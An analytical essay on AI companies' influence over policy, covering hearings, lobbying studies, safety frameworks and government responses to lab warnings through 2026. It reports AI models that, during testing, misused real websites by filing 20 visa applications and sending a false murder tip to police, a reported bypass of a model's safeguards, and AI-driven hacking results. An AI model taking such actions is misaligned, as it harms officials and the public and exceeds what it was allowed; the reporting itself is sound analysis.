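Blumenthal chaired both hearings, so Altman's caveat certainly reached him. But Blumenthal's list also included screening X-rays, which AI could already do in 2023, and people speaking off the cuff often drop caveats. Leach doesn't count how often senators kept them. Someone could do so by listing every qualified claim witnesses made, including both warnings and promises, and checking whether senators kept the caveat each time they repeated the claim.

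The order of the remarks weakens Leach's examples for the other two assumptions. William Dally of NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Leach writes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but he used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified. Senator Chris Coons also raised the Chinese government's values at the first hearing, almost a year before the executive Leach quotes warned against the "Chinese model". These senators may have picked up the ideas from industry earlier, but not from the testimony she quotes.

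Leach also argues that a belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing AI down. Blumenthal did say that he didn't expect a pause, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced general-purpose models. That is far more demanding than Leach's account would predict. The proposal may also be a trace of a lab's message, because Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing. But Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, had called for a new agency at the same hearing, so the proposal can't be attributed to Altman's influence alone.

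Leach's finding about lost caveats is separate from her doubts about the technology. She writes that AI models copy their training material without learning or understanding, and that the industry's "everything machines" will never live up to the hype. Later progress has partly weakened these doubts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in an international review of AI safety that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which is hard to do by copying. Blumenthal's remark was still misleading when he made it, because a senator deciding in 2023 how much risk to accept needed to know which benefits already existed, even if AI cures cancer later.

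### Channels outside the hearing room

Most contact between companies and officials happens in private. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews that the lead researcher held in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including a serving and a former congressional staffer. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel as important.

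| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or supply researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
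| Media capture | Influence coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Other channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, came up less often than the top six.

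The interviewer showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the figure of 15 indicates wide agreement that agenda-setting matters but doesn't measure how much policy it changed. The researchers approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which excluded both self-serving denials and the people who knew what the companies were trying to achieve.

Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mostly feared weak rules, whereas labs are often accused of wanting strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of these said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant to newcomers who would need a billion dollars to train a model anyway.

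The former staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, a subtle form of agenda-setting, and compared this to how the military can win an argument about strategy by producing more statistics than its critics. The details may all be accurate, and officials need some of them to write a workable law. But discussing how to measure a model's abilities leaves officials less time to discuss who should pay when the model causes harm.

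*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar conduct in 100 news stories. It lists 27 patterns, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "undermining risks/harms", and counts 249 instances, a total that combines two very different samples.

| | 25 stories from the researchers' own collection | 75 Reuters stories |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
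| Instances per story | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Stories with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Stories with officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Stories with no capture | 0 | 11 |

The researchers built their own collection by sharing stories about regulation and capture, so it's unsurprising that all 25 stories in it contained some capture. The Reuters stories came from a systematic search around three international AI summits. About 12 of the 100 stories mentioned lobbying, and ten of those came from the researchers' own collection.

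The 3% for Reuters is much more likely to mean that Reuters seldom reported lobbying than that companies did little of it, since interviewees identified advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews for Wei and colleagues. Reporters rarely hear about a private dinner, and almost never about a clause that an official removed before the draft was published. News also overcounts some things, since several stories may cover one dispute and the list of patterns has no label for a company that lobbied and lost.

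The labels also depend heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each story independently, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. For 35 stories they had no pattern in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen differently. One label, "Government adopting industry framing", requires the labeller to know where an official got an idea. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, which finance ministers were making long before AI labs existed. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether any of this conduct affected regulation.

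Formal consultations leave a fuller record, because US agencies publish the written comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. These results are the opposite of what the theory being tested predicts, which is that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material.

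About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, but other groups cited their own about as often. Thirty-eight commenters, spread across every type of organisation, made 55% of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that commenters are unlikely to capture regulators with information through comments alone. But the business category covers many kinds of company, and a famous lab may cite little because officials already treat it as an authority. A reference to a lab's comment in a final rule wouldn't prove that the comment influenced the rule. In a study of 854 federal rules cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies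 often mention a comment, particularly one from a well-resourced group, to protect themselves in court when they reject it.

### Whose attention moves first

Agenda-setting ranked first in the interviews, and a time series is one way to look for it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion of AI led discussion in Congress between 2017 and 2019. The study used 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. It used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics, or competition between countries.

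The simpler of two models was:

messages from Congress in a week = *a* + *b* × public messages that week + error

The error term allowed for trends and for busy weeks carrying over into the next. The table shows how much more Congress posted when public messages were one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual rise.

| Subject | Congress's average messages per week | Additional messages | Increase |
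|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% (could be chance) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% (could be chance) |

The association was much weaker in the other direction, where a similar rise in messages from Congress went with a 2.4% rise in public messages. A second model, which predicted each group's messages from all three groups' messages in the previous two weeks, also suggested that the public led.

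Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics. But all of Congress produced about two such messages a week, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and 13% is not clearly different from 20%. The study's "public" is people who put #AI in a tweet, and they are probably closer to the technology business than most voters.

The study did not measure the labs' own messages, and product launches that enthusiasts noticed before Congress did could explain part of the result. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half in three years, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Something other than the hashtag's users must have driven the increase in Congress, perhaps academics, campaigners, the press or the labs' published principles. Researchers could test for the labs' influence by adding their blog posts to the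 model as a fourth series.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from 18 state committees set up to study AI. For each of nine sectors, they gave each report up to two points for discussing benefits and up to two for discussing risks. On government services, the reports scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture.

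They also compared the dangers the reports mentioned with those in 65 research documents on AI risk.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI working unequally well for different groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

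(The text of the study gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be about 17%, so the 16% is probably right.)

Many of the outside participants in these committees' work came from industry. Of the 35 in New Jersey, 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The state's report advised against waiting to adopt AI because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", which resembles the talk of inevitability in the Senate.

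By 2024 the heads of the leading labs had spent a year talking about weapons and loss of control, but the committees took up the benefits and left out most of the warnings. They therefore did not simply absorb what the labs were publishing. One reason may be that the companies that attended, such as Microsoft and local start-ups, wanted to sell services to states. Another is that many committees had to advise on how state agencies should use AI, where biased decisions are a more obvious problem than loss of control. The comparison with the 65 documents also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose those documents for their catalogues of risks.

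### How the safety framework became law

The idea of a safety framework is easier to trace than a general attitude because it has a name and typical clauses. It began as one company's policy and was a legal duty two years later.

| Date | Document | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Levels of dangerous ability, each with required safeguards, and a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready |
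| October 2023 | Britain's *Emerging processes* | Government encouragement for all the leading labs to publish such policies |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A pledge by 16 companies, later 20, to publish frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | A framework as part of a recognised way to comply with the AI Act |
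| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A legal duty on the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it |

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. They noted that most such practices were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of them by law.

The dates fit the view that Anthropic set the agenda. An executive at a US think tank also told Wei and colleagues that announcements like Anthropic's policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The executive said this in early 2024, before the Seoul commitments and well before either legal text, so it wasn't hindsight. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then spends little on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

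A good rival account is that outside researchers and officials shaped the idea from the start. Anthropic modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It worked on the policy with ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, which published its own general description of such policies the same month. Earlier in 2023, researchers from universities, nonprofits and several labs together proposed testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

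Outsiders were also prominent in the later stages. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over serious harm, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 1047's sponsor rewrote SB 53 along those lines. In Europe, independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter. Companies took part in the consultations, and Birhane and colleagues complain that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional.

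Anthropic's policy and Britain's document came out less than six weeks apart, so the dates don't show who influenced whom. British officials had been talking to the labs all summer while preparing for their summit. Drafts and emails from those months would be better evidence than the published texts. It is also hard to separate insiders from outsiders, since METR evaluates Anthropic's models and governments recruit from the labs.

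Tracing a single clause through these documents reveals more than tracing the policy's name. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause, and the Seoul commitments kept a version of it. So did the EU code, which has companies proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company can comply without promising to pause. But the law does protect employees who report dangers and require companies to report serious incidents to the state, and a company's own policy can't fully provide either.

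Most plausibly, Anthropic and its collaborators supplied the form of the document, and governments got other companies to adopt it and then made it binding. Labs could therefore have had a large influence on the kind of rule legislators chose and a smaller one on how strict it was.

The labs' frameworks may also have made other kinds of rules seem less necessary. In 2023 senators were discussing licences, and by 2025 the main American law required companies to publish documents. An official who could point to a dozen published frameworks had an easier alternative to creating a licensing agency. But licensing would have been difficult anyway after the veto of SB 1047 and with a new administration in Washington that saw AI rules as barriers to innovation.

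### Support for regulation and positions on bills

A lab commits itself to very little by saying it favours regulation, so its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. In 2022, for example, OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, but in May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

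Later bills forced companies to take more definite positions.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, now law) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before the governor signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it, saying that the federal government should make such rules | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Signed |
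| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed | Refused to sign |

Google also opposed SB 1047, and it signed the EU code while warning that European rules could slow the development of AI there.

A company can sincerely support regulation and still oppose a particular bill. Prominent academics and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and a national law would have advantages over fifty state laws. But the argument for federal rules is less convincing from a company that also resists them. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be disastrous, and that is roughly what a licensing agency would do. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but an official who had relied on his 2023 testimony to predict what OpenAI would accept would have been wrong.

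Anthropic's positions match its public statements better than OpenAI's do. It endorsed SB 53, and in 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws while OpenAI was asking the federal government to shield companies from state rules. But the endorsement is limited evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards. SB 1047 would have demanded more of the company, and Anthropic first asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The strongest evidence would be support for a requirement that Anthropic did not already meet and would find hard to meet.

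A company can also praise regulation under its own name while a trade association it helps to fund lobbies against it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. This fits such a division of labour but is only suggestive, because they did not check which companies belonged to which associations. They also point out that companies calling for "evidence-based policymaking" supplied less evidence than almost everyone else, which is a fair criticism of a company that could provide the evidence it asks officials to wait for.

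The volume of lobbying is easier to document than its content. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures show that companies have much better access than their critics, but they don't show what the companies asked for. A lobbyist for Anthropic and one for Meta count equally, even if one supports a bill and the other opposes it.

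By 2026 the disagreement between companies had reached election campaigns. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favoured light regulation. One of its first targets was the New York legislator who had sponsored that state's AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In November, Amodei was still calling for legislation. A donation of that size costs a company far more than publishing an essay, which suggests that Anthropic's support for some regulation is real. The donation doesn't show which clauses Anthropic's staff ask legislators to soften while a bill is being drafted, and the meetings where they make those requests rarely leave a public record.

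## Warnings of danger and how governments responded, 2019 to 2026

A lab's warning about one of its own models gives researchers a message with a date and a definite subject, which they rarely have. They can then compare what officials did before and after the warning.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It feared people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation, so it published only a version less than a tenth the size. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had released their own copy.

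Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes that June, but no government restricted language models as a result. GPT-2 soon looked harmless compared with its successors. Critics still cite it as a false alarm, which is a little unfair, since OpenAI had said it was unsure of the danger and wanted to test a cautious way of releasing models. Clark and Dario Amodei, who was also at OpenAI then, later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld a model seven years after GPT-2.

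### Claude Mythos Preview, March and April 2026

Officials heard about Mythos shortly before the public did. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune had obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber abilities. Reuters, citing CNBC, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of several AI and security companies about cyberattacks about a week before the release (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*).

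Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser, and that it had no plans for a general release. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their own software first.

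The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that officials had arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk".

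News of the meeting came out on 9 and 10 April. The Bank of Canada met Canada's big lenders on the 10th, and the following week finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Many wanted to talk about Mythos instead. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called for a governance framework and described Anthropic as a responsible company.

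### What Britain's tests confirmed

The first detailed government test results came on 13 April, six days after the bank meeting. The table compares Anthropic's claims with the results in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Anthropic's claim | What the institute confirmed | What it could not determine |
|---|---|---|
| AI can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws | The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025 | How it compares with human experts, since the results include no human scores |
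| The model found flaws and developed many attacks with no human steering | It took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task, in 3 of 10 attempts, after testers had directed it and given it network access | Whether it could do this against active defenders, since the simulation had none |
| It found thousands of serious flaws in important software | Nothing, because the institute used prepared exercises | How many of those flaws were real and serious |
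| The consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe | It can attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside the network | Whether it could attack well-defended systems or industrial equipment |
| Other models will soon have these abilities | More such models are likely | When they will arrive |

The institute confirmed a real advance, but its results support some officials' fears more than others. Bessent and Powell had called in five of the country's largest banks, which are far from small or weakly defended. Vance was more worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. The tests support his concern much better, though the model got stuck in the office network of a simulated industrial site and never reached the machinery.

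Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the results supported Anthropic's claims, while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, stressed that the model took over the network in "only" three attempts out of ten. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten attempts unnoticed would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). But real attackers may not get ten tries, and the simulation did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

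A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three network takeovers to six could easily be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before.

Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model had found thousands of software flaws. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that so large a claim relied on so few reviews. But 198 reports would be enough if Anthropic had picked them at random, since the margin of error would be only about 4 percentage points. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*,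 raised a better objection, that nobody outside the company knew how often the model flagged correct code. He noted that similar models find nearly every real bug but also report plausible bugs that don't exist.

Mozilla later patched 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Engineers don't usually patch flaws that aren't real, so these figures are good evidence that the model finds many real ones, though they don't show the rate of false alarms.

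### Private briefings and the public post

The private briefings probably prompted the White House and the Treasury to act. An Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill, in *Anthropic's Mythos spooks DC* (2026), that the company had briefed senior officials before the release, and the Journal reported that a White House briefing contributed to Vance's concern. Bessent is unlikely to have gathered five bank chiefs at the Treasury on Tuesday, the same day as the blog post, without earlier warning. The public post may still have affected the timing, since the banks would have started asking questions as soon as they saw it.

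The date of Vance's call with the companies is less certain. CNBC put it a week before the announcement, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* put it later in April, in the same week as a Bloomberg report on unauthorised access to Mythos. Their lists of participants also differ, so there may have been two calls. At least one had taken place by 10 April, when Reuters summarised CNBC's report.

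Officials in other countries had much less private information. Several European regulators told the Financial Times that they had been left in the dark, and most had not been able to test the model. They had to rely on Anthropic's public claims and on the news that Bessent and Powell were alarmed. Bessent's information came at least partly from Anthropic, so his alarm did not independently confirm the company's claims. Even in Washington, few agencies could check for themselves. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA, the federal agency that leads on cyber defence, but that CISA still had no access to the model.

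The draft leaked in March also makes it harder to separate the effects of private briefings from those of public information, because officials without a briefing could have read about the model in Fortune. So the Treasury and the White House probably acted on what Anthropic told them privately, while most officials at the IMF meetings probably acted on what they read in the news.

### From alarm to policy

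The Trump administration took office opposed to talk of AI's dangers. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

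Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had compared the planned process to the approval of new drugs and that colleagues quickly contradicted him. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House delayed the executive order again on 21 May. Mythos had much less effect on the White House's requirements for companies than on its discussions. The order issued in June made early government access to models voluntary.

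The strictest action that spring was against Anthropic itself. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version of the model for general use, with safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without approval. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

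Officials used Anthropic's warnings to justify the controls. One told Politico that a company cannot tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*). But the warnings were only part of the cause. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. On 26 June it relaxed the controls on Mythos but not on Fable.

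### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September the labs' warnings became much broader. Amodei published his essay on slowing the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Both chief executives said the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent tests before release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Express. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had just resigned and publicly called for a pause.

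Analysts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before the midterm elections and their planned share listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers such as military AI. The experiments on readers did not test this version of the distraction argument, which concerns institutions. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

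Washington's reaction was mixed. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Yet *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (Gold, 2026) reported that the AI executives who visited in late September were more likely to be celebrated than scolded. A month later the mood had soured, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported complaints from both parties.

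Those critics objected to different things. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno attacked Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Republican Senator John Curtis thought the industry explained AI's value to the public poorly. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna accused executives like Altman of asking the world to accept some harm in return for the benefits, which is a complaint about complacency. Lawmakers also disliked hearing the same executive promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in one appearance.

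Officials also complained about how Anthropic disclosed incidents, and one told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had misused real websites during testing. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, and another incident involved a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump late that month but did not mention such incidents. Anthropic told federal officials about them on 8 October and published a report the next evening.

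Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Curi's account does not establish how much Amodei knew when he met Trump, and a company needs some time to find out what happened. The delay lasted between one and two and a half weeks, while California allows 15 days to report far more serious incidents. But Anthropic had spent that month telling governments that AI was dangerous and that companies should be open about it, so even a short delay looked bad.

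The White House responded at once. Leaders of its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said it was "not optional" for companies to disclose such incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

Anthropic then confused its allies with a draft safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had mostly opposed. One of its senior policy staff withdrew parts of the bill. Anthropic said it opposed overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replaced them. OpenAI faced similar distrust. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called its proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

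### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

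This time the government acted before the public statement. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move, so the statement three days later cannot have prompted it. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

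The confirmation makes it very unlikely that the labs invented the finding. The public still doesn't know which algorithms are weak, how much an attack would cost or how the agency checked the result. Withholding the methods is sensible because publishing them could help an attacker, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from judging how serious the problem is. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

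A lab can make a secret finding easier to check later. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents describing unpatched vulnerabilities. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and it changes if the document does. When Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can confirm that it wrote them before 7 April. If it published hashes for all the model's reports, including the mistaken ones, and later released every report, readers could also calculate the rate of false alarms.

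### Whether warnings are marketing

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the AI industry's warnings of danger work as "sophisticated marketing hype". In their view, a company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful that technology is. They point out that people usually start moral panics about somebody else, but AI executives spread alarm about their own products while asking for capital, subsidised energy infrastructure and looser environmental oversight.

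Mythos gives this argument some support, because the warning attracted a prospective customer. A senior executive at a European bank told the Financial Times that it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true, but that the bank was talking to Anthropic to get a look at the model. Anthropic also announced that, after using their $100 million in free credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

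But a warning sells a product only when the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. A bank wants a model that finds security flaws because criminals would want it too, but no customer wants a model that files false visa applications. The marketing argument therefore explains the Mythos announcement much better than it explains the October disclosures or warnings that labs may lose control of their models. Investors might still see an uncontrollable model as a sign of power, but they would also have to worry about lawsuits.

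Some warnings are also true. The British institute's tests, the patched flaws and the British cyber agency's confirmation all support claims that sceptics had reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* collected about fifteen public benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", said in April that the cyber threat was "more on the real side". He argued that a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding bugs, which is a reason that does not depend on trusting Anthropic (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

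But a warning's accuracy doesn't show why the company issued it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools. She also said that restricting the model let the company look responsible while keeping outside experts from checking its claims. Britain's institute got access, which weakens the second complaint, but most independent researchers did not.

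Defenders of the labs also point out that warnings invite regulation, which companies normally avoid. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for two weeks in June, partly because officials believed its warnings. But a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it. Kahn describes Anthropic as having repeatedly misjudged Washington, and a loss it did not foresee is weak evidence of why it issued the warning. Sacks would add that the company wanted regulation all along, because strict rules would keep out smaller rivals. The June controls fit that theory badly, since they restricted Anthropic and left its competitors free to sell.

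Some kinds of evidence could help distinguish a sincere warning from a sales pitch, because they are more likely to appear with one than with the other.

| Evidence | Points to sincerity | Points to a sales pitch | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff privately gave the same estimate of the danger | Staff privately thought the danger smaller | Not public |
| Comparison with rivals | The lab says that others will soon catch up | The lab presents its model as unique | Clark said it was not a "special model" and that rivals would match it within months |
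| Failures | The lab publishes false alarms | The lab publishes only successes | No rate of false alarms at launch |
| Access | Sceptics can test the model | Only partners and customers can | Britain's institute could, most outside experts could not |
| Conduct when the warning becomes expensive | The lab stands by it | The lab plays the danger down | Anthropic disputed the danger of the Fable bypass |

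Clark's remark is the best evidence that the warnings were not purely a sales pitch, because a seller gains little by telling customers that they will soon be able to buy the same thing elsewhere. He was also right, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by 5 May, according to Axios.

Anthropic's behaviour in June is harder to interpret. In April it had called the model exceptional, but in June it argued that the bypass unlocked only some of the model's abilities and that other models could already do the same. The two positions are compatible because rivals had caught up by June, though the second also suited Anthropic. More than 100 independent security experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

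Internal documents would be the most informative evidence. A lawsuit might force a lab to produce them, and they might show that both explanations are partly right. The engineers who tested Mythos could have been frightened by it while the people who wrote the announcement saw an opportunity.

### What these episodes show about cause

The evidence that Mythos changed governments' agenda is strong. Officials named the model, met about it within days and dropped topics they had planned to discuss. It is harder to say what they would have done if Anthropic had not issued a warning. GPT-5.5 had similar abilities within a month, so governments would probably have faced the same problem by May. The warning may have brought their response forward by only a few weeks, though those weeks mattered to companies that used them to patch their software.

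In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. This warning described a real attack, and it came from the same company, on the same subject and under the same administration as the later warning about Mythos. Yet Axios called Mythos the first model to trigger panic. Anthropic's private briefings might explain the difference, but so might Mythos's much greater abilities, and two cases are too few to separate those explanations.

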